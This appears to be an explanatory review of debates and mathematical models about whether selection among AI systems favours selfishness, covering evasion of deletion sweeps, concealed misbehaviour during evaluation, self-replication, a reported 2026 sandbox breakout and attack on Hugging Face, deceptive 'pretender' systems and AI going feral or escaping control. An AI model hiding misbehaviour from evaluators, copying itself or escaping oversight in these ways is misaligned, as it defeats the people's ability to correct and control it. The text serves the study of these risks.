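The economist Tyler Cowen objected instead to the lack of a formal model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asked why someone who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent had offered only verbal arguments, when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models.

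Cowen argued that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor, so AI should evolve to please us, at least for a while. He doubted that this would favour ruthlessness, since most people don't look for ruthless employees or research assistants.

Cowen also argued that people can treat the management of AI systems as a principal-agent problem, in which an employer cannot watch a worker's effort but can design a contract that rewards good results. He suggested that such contracts could work very well for AI systems that do not mind risk and tolerably well for those that do. If the systems shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them, and they would leave no successors.

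Cowen was right that the conclusion depends on what people choose, and that Hendrycks had not worked this out. But Cowen's own two ideas do not settle the matter. A system can please users without benefiting them, as flattering chatbots do, and a contract gives an AI an incentive only if the AI values what the contract offers. Cowen also limited both ideas to the early stages of AI evolution, while Hendrycks was mainly concerned with the later ones. Researchers have since built models of the kind Cowen wanted, including the one in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

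### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that a process can be more or less Darwinian. He distinguished paradigmatic cases, which show natural selection at full strength, from marginal ones. In one marginal case, an empire may outgrow its neighbours because of its institutions but have no offspring. Most computer viruses are another, because they copy themselves without variation and so cannot adapt.

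Selection processes can differ along seven dimensions. Boudry and Friederich discuss where AI falls on four of them (copying, variation, inheritance and choice). Where it falls on the other three can be judged from how developers build and sell models.

| Dimension | Paradigmatic natural selection | AI development now |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Very high but imperfect; after repair, at most about one error per 10 billion DNA letters | Usually exact, so copying errors supply little variation |
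| Variation | Random and mostly small | Mostly deliberate, and sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From predecessors, competitors and published research |
| Specialised reproduction | In most animals, only egg and sperm cells pass on genes | No separate reproductive part; weights, data and methods can all carry over |
| Effect of small changes | Usually small, so a population can improve gradually | Often small, but engineers can also jump to a distant design |
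| Reason for success | Largely the individual's own features | Partly the model's features, partly price, marketing and access to customers |
| Choice of survivors | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

AI development is thus far from the paradigm on most counts. Boudry and Friederich consider the last one the most important. They argue that even if variation were random, intelligent selectors would fundamentally change what a process produces. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't matter for Lewontin's conditions. However, it matters a great deal for predicting traits, and Hendrycks's evidence about traits comes from lions, cuckoos and liver flukes, which humans do not breed.

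Boudry and Friederich's main counterexample is dogs. Breeders of many kinds of dog have selected for meekness and obedience, and owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least do not breed from it. Such breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces nearly the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders have deliberately produced fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems are likewise not necessarily safe, since an army that keeps only its most lethal systems is also domesticating them.

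Boudry and Friederich then ask whether market competition could take the choice away from people. They consider older technologies, including aviation and nuclear power. Early critics predicted that competition among operators would erode nuclear safety, but nuclear power has become one of the safest sources per unit of energy. Boudry and Friederich attribute such successes partly to strict regulation and liability laws, so the successes don't show that competition alone is harmless. AI may also be harder to regulate. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general AI system could cause harm in many unrelated ways, and its developers do not fully understand how it works.

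Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding heredity. They concede that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when domesticated potatoes turned poisonous. Farmers could simply stop planting those potatoes. Whether people could withdraw a faulty AI system as easily depends on how capable it is and how much they rely on it.

A further objection is that an AI system might know what its developers are looking for and hide its selfishness until after release. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, since a system needs selfish aims before it has any reason to hide them. A Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations of models without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't rule out other dangers, because training or ordinary means-end reasoning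 might produce the first selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people facing a catastrophe would take little comfort from knowing that natural selection had not caused it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks only about AI systems that "go feral", as an animal does when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, with some variation, and competed for computing power and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to become domineering and resist shutdown. A reckless person might start such a contest deliberately, or someone might release the systems by mistake.

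Even then, they suggest, blind evolution need not take over, because highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors, much as people increasingly plan the breeding of other species. But these systems would plan by their own criteria, and the argument gives no reason to think that human welfare would be among them.

### Why breeders might lose control

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller and colleagues distinguish human-controlled breeder settings from uncontrolled ecosystem settings. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and the co-authors include Steels, an AI researcher, and Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist. They define "evolvable AI" as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They think such systems could become dangerous well before they match human intelligence. Bacteria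 and viruses, for example, do enormous harm without any intelligence.

According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors accept that catastrophe is less likely while people keep a breeder's control. They doubt that people can keep it, mainly because AI companies select for cognitive capacity. Farmers have selected cattle for milk, maize for the size of its stalks and other animals for the colour of their fur, and these traits have little effect on an owner's ability to manage a plant or animal. But a farmer controls a cow largely because he is cleverer than it is. In a passage quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and his co-authors write that selecting AI for cognitive capacity is "closing the very gap that enables human control".

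Selection could increase a dangerous ability even if nobody wants it. For example, customers prefer a programming assistant that is better at finding flaws in code, so developers keep it. The same skill would help it find flaws in the software that confines it. But an ability to escape does not imply any tendency to try, so selection for intelligence does not explain why a system would attempt it.

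Their second reason is that AI systems have many breeders. When a company publishes its model's weights, thousands of users and hobbyists can copy and modify them. The company may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may prefer versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may prefer versions that evade filters.

Their third reason is an analogy with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and so give an advantage to the few that resist them. Suppose 100,000 unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and 100 of them are unusually good at hiding. A sweep deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving 999 and 50, so the hidden type's share rises from 0.1 to almost 5 per cent. If the population grows back to 100,000 in the same proportions, a second sweep raises that share to 71 per cent. Only a sweep that removes every copy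 avoids the problem. Something similar could happen in a breeder setting if developers discard the models they catch misbehaving and keep those that misbehave undetected.

Müller and his co-authors also think some current methods are moving closer to an ecosystem setting. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Some modifications make the agents better at writing further modifications. Boudry objects that people still set the tests, which are programming tasks such as fixing bugs, and that an agent gets descendants mainly by scoring well on them. He seems right about this case. A breeding programme with automated steps still has a breeder if a person decides what counts as success and can stop the programme.

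### The exchange of 2026

Boudry thinks evolution is a more serious route to dangerous AI than instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures, whereas the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. But he thinks evolution of that kind is a long way off. In July the journal published a condensed version of his essay as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he called the three authors' assessment of how close the danger is "overstated".

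Boudry responds to the worry about intelligence with the example of chess programs. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster without having become harder to control. The example supports his claim that capability and a wish to dominate are separate. It is weaker evidence on whether people can control a system that does misbehave, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, and skill at chess does not help it get out of a computer.

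Many users modify AI systems, but Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked that way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crops and breeds of dog. Such variety should make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish in the same way. That is a reasonable prediction about most systems, but a dangerous self-copying lineage would need to arise only once. Boudry adds that when criminals breed AI for attacks, or companies breed it to be addictive, the harm comes from human intentions, much as it does with cigarettes. This distinction helps in deciding whom to regulate, but it does not make the harm less serious.

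Boudry also finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe, and he points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He adds that well-behaved AI systems would help people hunt down the feral ones.

The comparison with parasites is weaker than it looks. A parasite that depends on one host species tends to die out with it, but one that can live on several may destroy some of them, as a skin fungus has done to dozens of amphibian species. Feral AI would depend on computers and electricity, and would need people only as long as they were necessary to keep those running. Boudry acknowledges that early humans were an exception to his rule when they hunted large mammals to extinction, but he thinks feral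 AI would face stronger opponents than those humans did.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) rely chiefly on the precautionary principle. The best-known form of the principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also find it alarming that their own intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but relying on intuition is inconsistent with their statement that the threat is "too grave to be left to intuition".

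They also argued that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog, and that behavioural tests are bad at revealing rare failures. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no such failures, but if customers then gave the model 100 million tasks, it would fail catastrophically about 100 times. This worry does not depend on selfishness or natural selection, and it applies even to a breeder with complete control.

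As evidence that the danger is near, the reply cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies on other machines. It says that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that they could allow an ecosystem setting to begin.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that precaution can also do harm. When several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, they left people exposed to Covid, which caused far more clots. He allowed that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. However, the precautionary principle concerns what to do under uncertainty, so it could justify acting early even if no one has shown that the danger is close.

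He also disputes the claim that models already deceive people. In biology, he argues, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a language model's spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This goes too far, because if users prefer a chatbot that flatters them or makes its work look better than it is, the developer has a reason to keep that model and build its successor from it. Hendrycks had already listed appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI to spread.

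### Where the two sides agree and what divides them

The PNAS paper agrees with Boudry and Friederich more than the articles' titles suggest. Like them, it distinguishes human-controlled breeding from uncontrolled evolution and considers uncontrolled evolution among AI systems dangerous. Boudry even endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Hendrycks differs more from the others, since he thinks ordinary competition between companies may be enough to produce selfish systems.

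Their factual disagreement is about how close present AI systems are to sustaining an evolving population outside human control. One successful self-copy is not enough to show that a system can do this, because the copies would have to keep running, make further copies, and pass on differences that affect how well they spread, while people were trying to remove them.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make the question easier to investigate by listing five things to look for:

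- systems that copy themselves or start new instances
- instructions, memories or tools that persist from one version to the next
- ways of changing what persists
- pressures that favour some versions over others
- access to outside resources such as browsers and cloud computers

Several of these already exist in some form. Rana and Singh describe an experimental agent that rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it works. But none of the participants reports a case in which all five occurred together and continued without human control. The available evidence therefore favours Boudry's description of the present situation. It gives less support to any confident estimate of how long that situation will last, because the missing steps depend partly on technical abilities that AI companies are improving for other reasons.

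A reader who commented on Boudry's essay thought events had already made its argument out of date. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People lost control of what those agents did, although they still controlled which models would have successors, and this second kind of control distinguishes a breeder setting from an ecosystem setting. But a system that can get around the first kind of control may also be able to attack the second, so the incident weakens the assurance that domestication offers.

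### A possible merger of humans and AI

Müller and his co-authors describe evolvable AI as a possible new "major transition", a term that Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith used for rare changes such as single cells joining to form bodies. On HUN-REN's website, Szathmáry warns that AI could replace humans or at least dominate them. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers a third possibility, that humans and AI become parts of a single evolutionary individual.

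Heavy reliance on AI would not be enough for this, because selection would have to act on a person and an AI system as a unit. That would require the two to leave descendants together, for example if children inherited their parents' AI along with their genes. At present, people can change assistants whenever they like, and assistants spread whether or not their users have children.

Such a merger could preserve humanity without serving human welfare. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now exist in enormous numbers, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot survive outside the cell.

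## Mathematical models of AI populations and human survival

The formal models that researchers have built since Cowen's request show which assumptions an argument for human extinction depends on, and how much the answer changes when one of them changes. They are not forecasts, because nobody has data on evolving populations of AI systems.

### AI systems that design their own successors

Harris models a future in which AI systems write the programs that replace them. Each program has a fixed probability of producing each of its possible successors. People decide how much computing power a program's successors receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. People therefore still control copying, as a breeder does, but they no longer control variation.

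Later mutations can reverse a mutation in DNA, but an AI system might replace itself with a program it barely resembles, and the number of different programs that would fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore assumes that a lineage of AI systems never returns to an earlier design, and he represents the possible designs as a tree that keeps branching.

Fitness need not rise in such a tree. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, fitness falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. People cannot select a fitter program because none appears. Fisher's result that selection raises mean fitness assumes that offspring are exactly as fit as their parents, but in this example all of the change in fitness comes from the loss between parent and offspring. Harris grants that it seems odd for an intelligent system to design worse successors,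 but points out that a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a later success.

A program's own fitness is thus a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Harris measures their success with what he calls the lineage exponent. If Z(t) is the size of a lineage t generations after it starts from one copy of a program, the exponent is the value that Z(t)^(1/t) approaches as t grows. This is roughly the factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage has 3 members after one generation and stays at 3, while B's has 1 member after one generation, 4 after three and 512 after ten. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2.

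The exponent is a geometric mean, so bad generations count heavily. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 4 and 0.25 does not grow, although its ordinary average fitness is above 2. Harris also proves that a program's descendants can never have a higher exponent than the program itself, because its lineage includes theirs. If all the exponents exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it did well at first.

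Fitness does rise under a condition that Harris calls η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach or approach, and nearly all programs come close to it. This happens because the locked copies preserve every good design. For example, if a program with a fitness of 1.9 appears among locked lines with a fitness of 1.5, and all its redesigned successors are useless, its locked copies still gain on those lines by a factor of 1.27 per generation, or about 113 over 20 generations. Some chance of producing an equally fit successor would not be enough, because average fitness could then keep fluctuating.

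An AI company can easily keep a copy of an old model. It is harder to ensure that people never change what they reward, which the theory requires because it gives each program a fixed fitness. The upper limit on fitness also matters, because without it a new program can be so fit that it swamps all the locked copies made so far, even though most of its own successors are useless. This can happen repeatedly.

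Even when fitness reaches its maximum, people may not benefit. If the average benefit to people depends smoothly on fitness, it settles at whatever value corresponds to the highest fitness, which could be high or low. Convergence also applies only to nearly all programs. If 99.99 per cent of a million programs are close to the maximum, 100 are not, and Harris notes that this is little comfort if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

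### Why selection can favour capability and deception together

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving its human evaluators. He proves that both contributions rise to their highest reachable values if there is locking and fitness has an upper limit.

In an example with invented numbers, capability contributes at most 1.5 to fitness and deception at most 0.3. The most capable honest lineage multiplies by 1.5 per generation and an equally capable deceptive one by 1.8, so the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows about 38-fold over 20 generations. A deceptive lineage of mediocre capability, with a fitness of 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3, grows more slowly than both. Evaluators who reward what looks good to them would therefore get systems that are both very capable and very deceptive, even if no program planned this.

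This result depends mainly on the assumption that the two contributions are independent and add up. If a system had to neglect its real work to deceive, and this lowered its capability contribution to 1.1, its total would be 1.4 and the honest lineage would win. The theorem also assumes that deception raises fitness on average. If evaluators caught deception often enough that it lowered fitness instead, the same proof would show honesty spreading. The result is a reason to find out whether deception raises fitness under a particular method of evaluation, and it explains why Harris prefers objective tests to human judgement.

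His theory leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the merging of different programs. It also does not model a human population, and in it people never lose control of the computing power. It can therefore help predict what kinds of systems people would get from a given way of selecting them, but it cannot show whether people would survive.

### When selection favours helping people

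In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, examine this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They find that dependence alone is not enough to make machines help people. If an AI lineage makes people richer and better able to support AI systems, its competitors benefit as well, but only the helpful lineage bears the burden of helping. Selection can favour help only if the helpful lineage gets a benefit that its competitors do not.

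In the model, people can provide this advantage by restoring helpful systems after a failure. In each AI generation, a cycle of training and deployment that lasts between three months and a year, every running copy in a lineage either helps people or puts all its resources into its own reproduction. Lo and Zhao call the second kind of behaviour self-directed. Four quantities determine what selection favours:

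- p is the probability of a shock in any one generation, such as a fault in the shared weights or a failure of the power supply, which hits every copy in the lineage.
- c is the cost of helping, so that if a self-directed copy leaves m copies in a normal generation, a helpful one leaves m(1 − c).
- s is people's targeting accuracy. After a shock they restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s = 1 is perfect and s = 0.5 is no better than chance.
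- a is the lineage's own capacity to recover from a shock, divided by the capacity that people supply.

The simplest case has perfect targeting and no recovery without people (s = 1, a = 0). If a share f of a lineage's copies is helpful, only that share can come back after a shock. In a normal generation, the lineage multiplies by m(1 − fc). Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Apart from terms that do not depend on f, that average is

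p × log(f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − fc)

At the maximum, the gain from slightly more help after shocks equals its cost in normal times:

p / f = (1 − p) × c / (1 − fc), which gives f = p / c

If shocks occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent, the favoured share of helpful copies is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.20. A lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest until the first shock destroys it. A lineage with only helpful copies survives, but its growth is reduced by the full 10 per cent in every generation. In the mixed lineage, the helpful copies act as limited insurance against shocks.

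With imperfect targeting and some capacity for independent recovery, the formula becomes

favoured share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The subtraction that contains 1 − s arises because self-directed copies sometimes get restored anyway. The one that contains a arises because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of people's goodwill. The table shows the results for p = 0.02 and c = 0.1.

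| Targeting accuracy (s) | Own recovery capacity relative to people's (a) | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.204 or more | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.0775 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 (the formula gives −0.045) |
| 0.855 or less | 0 | 0 |

Selection can therefore stop favouring help before AI systems become fully independent. With these numbers, the favoured share reaches zero when the systems' own recovery capacity is about a fifth of what people supply, even if people never make a mistake. If people are wrong more than about 14 per cent of the time, the share is zero even for systems with no recovery capacity of their own.

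### How the advantage of helping can disappear

The ratio a can rise because a lineage invests in recovering by itself. Once a unit of resources spent on this gives more protection than the same unit spent on helping people, selection switches abruptly from favouring help to favouring self-reliance. The ratio can also rise as the number of AI systems grows, because if people can supply only a fixed total amount of restoration, each copy gets less of it. With perfect targeting and a starting value of a = 0.01, the favoured share is 0.19. If the AI population then grows twentyfold with no change in technology, a rises to 0.2 and the favoured share falls to 0.004.

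Accurate targeting also takes effort, and the free-rider problem described earlier gives each person a reason to leave it to others. With the same p and c and no independent recovery, if some people target perfectly and the rest restore systems at random, selection favours any help only if at least 71 per cent target perfectly. Lo and Zhao show that carefulness can die out if too few people have it at the start, even when careful people keep part of the benefit. But they model carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations, and people can change their habits or set up an inspection agency much faster.

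These results all assume that people do nothing for helpful systems in normal times. Suppose people also give extra resources, such as hardware or capital, to systems they judge helpful, and let B be this reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. Selection then favours fully helpful behaviour whenever (2s − 1) × B is at least c. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough, however rare the shocks are, and the favoured share in the table rises from 0.0775 to 1.

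The model also assumes that the copies in a lineage choose independently, so that some can help while others look after themselves. This is doubtful for copies of a single model, which often respond in the same way to the same situation. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the case in which all the copies always do the same thing. A lineage then cannot reduce its risk by having only some copies help, and selection favours either full help or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and s = 0.9, their condition implies that selection favours no help, even if the systems cannot recover by themselves.

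### The share of help that human survival requires

The calculation so far shows what is best for an AI lineage. To find out whether it is enough for people, Lo and Zhao add an equation for the human population:

human growth rate = g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × h]

Here g is the growth rate without AI, which they assume is positive, and f is again the share of helpful behaviour. Helpful activity adds b to human growth per unit of exposure, and self-directed activity subtracts h. Exposure, E, is zero when there are no AI systems and rises with the number of AI systems per person.

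Suppose g is 0.1 per human generation, b and h are both 0.5, and f is 0.2. The part in brackets is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the human growth rate is 0.1 − 0.3E. The human population grows while AI systems are scarce, stops growing when E reaches one third, and falls by about 18 per cent per generation when E is 1.

The share that survival requires is the value of f at which growth is exactly zero when exposure is at its highest. Setting the equation to zero and solving for f gives

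required share = (h − g/E_max) / (b + h)

If exposure can rise without limit, g/E_max approaches zero and the required share is h/(b + h). With equal benefit and harm this is one half, so the favoured share of 0.20 is not enough. Selection can therefore favour some help to people, but not enough. If exposure could never exceed 0.3 in the example, the required share would be 0.167, and 0.20 would be enough. Nobody has measured exposure in this sense or its limit.

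Falling short of the required share means that human numbers start to fall once there are enough AI systems, but it does not by itself imply extinction. To prove that human numbers fall to zero, Lo and Zhao also assume that the AI population can outgrow the human one without any human help. A lineage with a = 0 cannot do this, since a shock destroys it if nobody restores it. The favoured share of 0.20 comes from this case, so the extinction theorem does not apply to it, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge in an appendix.

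The theorem does apply if a is 0.1 and targeting is still perfect. Suppose each copy leaves 1.5 copies in a normal generation and, without help, 0.1 copies in a shock. The average logarithm of growth is then 0.02 × log(0.1) + 0.98 × log(1.5) = 0.35, so the population grows by roughly 42 per cent per AI generation without help from people. There are at least 25 AI generations in each human generation, so AI systems easily outgrow people. The favoured share is 0.102, well below one half, and in the model the human population declines to zero.

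Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of p, c, targeting accuracy and required share from ranges they chose for illustration, with no rewards and a = 0. The favoured share exceeded the required share in 2.4 per cent of them. Making any one of the four ranges more favourable raised this to between 5.5 and 20.1 per cent, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7 per cent. A reward of 20 per cent in normal times raised the original figure to 36.4 per cent. They warn that none of these figures is a probability of survival. There is no record of suitable shocks from which to estimate p, for example, and the results depend heavily on the chosen ranges.

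The growth equation's most important assumption for human survival is that self-directed AI activity reduces human numbers, represented by a positive h. The paper does not derive this harm from land use, energy prices, violence or any other cause. An AI system that spends all its earnings on more servers counts as self-directed, yet it might do people no harm. If h were zero, the required share would be zero or less, and people would survive alongside completely self-directed AI. The model also treats survival as a matter of population growth and does not describe how well people live.

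### How dependence can prevent extinction

If AI systems need people to recover from shocks, they cannot do well for long while people disappear. Lo and Zhao model this by making the human capacity to restore AI systems depend on the number of people. When human numbers fall, people restore fewer AI systems after each shock, so the AI population shrinks. Exposure then falls too, and human numbers can recover. They prove that in this case the human population never dwindles to zero, provided exposure has an upper limit.

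In one simulation, the favoured share is 0.20 and the required share is 0.32. The human population declines as AI systems multiply, then a series of shocks makes the AI population collapse, people recover, and AI systems begin to grow again. This protection does not depend on AI systems being helpful enough, but it is weak. The theorem rules out a permanent decline to zero but not a catastrophic fall. The equations allow the human population to drop to a fraction of a person and then recover, whereas a real population could die out at that point.

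When AI systems can recover on their own and keep growing without people, the same link between the populations can work against people. A shrinking human population can restore fewer AI systems, which weakens selection for help, and less help speeds up the decline. The link can also work in people's favour, because a growing human population can restore more systems and so makes help more worthwhile. The outcome may depend on luck. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations that started from the same point and differed only in the timing of shocks, the favoured share rose above the required share within ten human generations. One successful run had five shocks in the first human generation, while one that ended badly had only one. Frequent shocks helped people by slowing the growth of the AI population.

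### Why helpfulness imposed by control can erode

At present, people can refuse to deploy systems that behave badly, without waiting for shocks. Lo and Zhao model this control as a penalty that reduces the number of copies a system leaves if evaluators judge it to be self-directed. Four types of system compete. Self-directed systems do not try to avoid the penalty. Each of the other strategies itself reduces the number of copies: by 10 per cent for compliant systems, which really help; by 15 per cent for pretenders, which only look helpful; and by 20 per cent for escapers, which spread outside the channels that people control. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the growth of each type relative to that of a self-directed system without a penalty.

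| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretender | Escaper | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretender |

A small penalty does not outweigh the advantage of not complying. A very large one favours systems that pretend to comply, because it falls too heavily on compliant systems that evaluators misjudge. Truly compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. The upper limit depends on the assumption that pretence always works and carries a disadvantage of only 15 per cent. If better evaluation raised that disadvantage to 20 per cent or more, compliant systems would grow fastest under any penalty above 12 per cent.

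Suppose people set the penalty well and nearly all systems are helpful, but control then ends, perhaps because AI systems can now copy themselves elsewhere. The penalty no longer affects growth, and the period of control has not changed which type does best without it, so selection moves the population towards whatever mix of types the remaining conditions favour.

The erosion can be fast. If people restore systems at random and helping carries a 5 per cent penalty, fully helpful lineages shrink by about 5 per cent relative to self-directed ones in each normal generation. With 50 AI generations in a human one and few shocks, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.077, of its starting value. A population that was 90 per cent helpful when control ended would be 41 per cent helpful one human generation later.

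The decline in helpful behaviour can also be slow. In simulations in which people continued to favour helpful systems after a shock, the average share of helpful behaviour was still at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended. Selection favoured shares between 0.20 and 0.48 in the long run, but the population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to them. Someone who checked on such a population after 20 years might wrongly conclude that it was permanently helpful.

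Erosion also requires variation for selection to act on. If control has removed every self-directed lineage, selection can make the population no less helpful than its least helpful remaining type, unless copying errors or redesign reintroduce self-directed behaviour. This suggests it matters a good deal whether control eliminates self-directed systems or only makes them rare.

### Selection between performance and rule-following

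Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use similar mathematics for a more everyday conflict, in which an AI agent cannot both complete its task and follow a rule of conduct. In one of their examples, someone asks an assistant to share a document that may be confidential.

In one model, all the copies in a lineage face the same decision. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent. Copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others do not. A single copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always completes the task, because that choice is rewarded 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time following the rule is rewarded, which happens after five generations on average.

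In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies complete the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, a strategy that biologists and economists call probability matching. If each rewarded copy leaves two copies, this lineage grows by about 21 per cent per generation, while a lineage that splits its copies equally does not grow. Each copy in the matching lineage is rewarded only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, so an individual copy would do better by always completing the task, which is rewarded 80 per cent of the time.

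Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of making the choice. Agents that consider only the task grow fastest in a sandbox, or test environment, that rewards only the task, but they die out once they enter an environment that also rewards conduct. Success in the sandbox is therefore not evidence that agents will behave well elsewhere. The researchers suggest interpreting the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face this way because the agents had a single measure of success, but they say the evidence does not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

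An agent can also give the task and the rule fixed weights and add them up. This avoids immediate extinction, but a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh any rule. In a simulated environment with rules that people never wanted broken, the best possible weights still produced an agent that would break a serious rule more than half the time if the task was important enough.

The third kind of agent learns from experience by counting. If it has met a situation n times and the environment rewarded the task in k of them, it completes the task with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). After ten cases with eight rewards for the task, the probability is 9/12, or 75 per cent. If people have never rewarded the task in 20 cases, it is 1/22, or about 5 per cent, and it keeps falling with further unrewarded cases. Raising the value of the task does not change these probabilities, so it cannot make the agent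 disobey. In the same simulation, after about nine encounters with each situation, the learning agent did better than the agent with the best fixed weights. Later training in a sandbox that rewards only the task can undo what the agent has learned, but this takes longer if it has had more experience with people.

Brennan and colleagues call this learning "socialisation", and they acknowledge that an agent learns what its environment rewards, which may not be what people should value. If supervisors overlook nine out of ten violations and reward the completed task each time, the agent learns to break the rule 90 per cent of the time, which is perfect adaptation by the model's standard.

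The result depends mostly on the assumption that all copies share the same outcome in each generation and that those that lose leave no descendants. If each copy faced its own customer, with independent outcomes, selection would favour always completing the task. If all copies shared the same outcome in only half of the generations, the best share would be 88 per cent. The model also leaves out deception and any effect of the agents on human numbers, so it applies to the agents' behaviour rather than to human survival.

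The result also does not carry over from selection to ordinary reinforcement learning. Brennan and colleagues consider training procedures that keep the successful copies and drop the rest. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a wrong choice only becomes a little less probable, and no lineage dies. With the 80 and 20 per cent rewards in their example, such training would raise the average reward by moving the agent towards always completing the task. It would therefore tend to produce the kind of agent whose lineage dies out under the selection they describe.

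## What human evolution shows about the gap between target and result

Mathematical models show what selection would do under stated assumptions, whereas human evolution is an actual case of it, so many writers on AI treat it as evidence. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of genes, yet it produced people who want food, sex, status and much else, and who use contraception when they do not want children. If such a long process did not give humans the aim of spreading their genes, training may not give an AI system the aim its developers intended.

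Figures on births seem to support the first half of this argument. The average number of children per woman fell from about five in the early 1960s to about 2.2 today, according to United Nations estimates. In more than half of all countries it is below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself, and in South Korea it has been below one since 2018. Births fell as people grew richer, so a shortage of food does not explain the decline. But the world population is about 8.3 billion, more than ever before, and the UN expects it to keep growing until the 2080s.

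### How training for one goal could produce another

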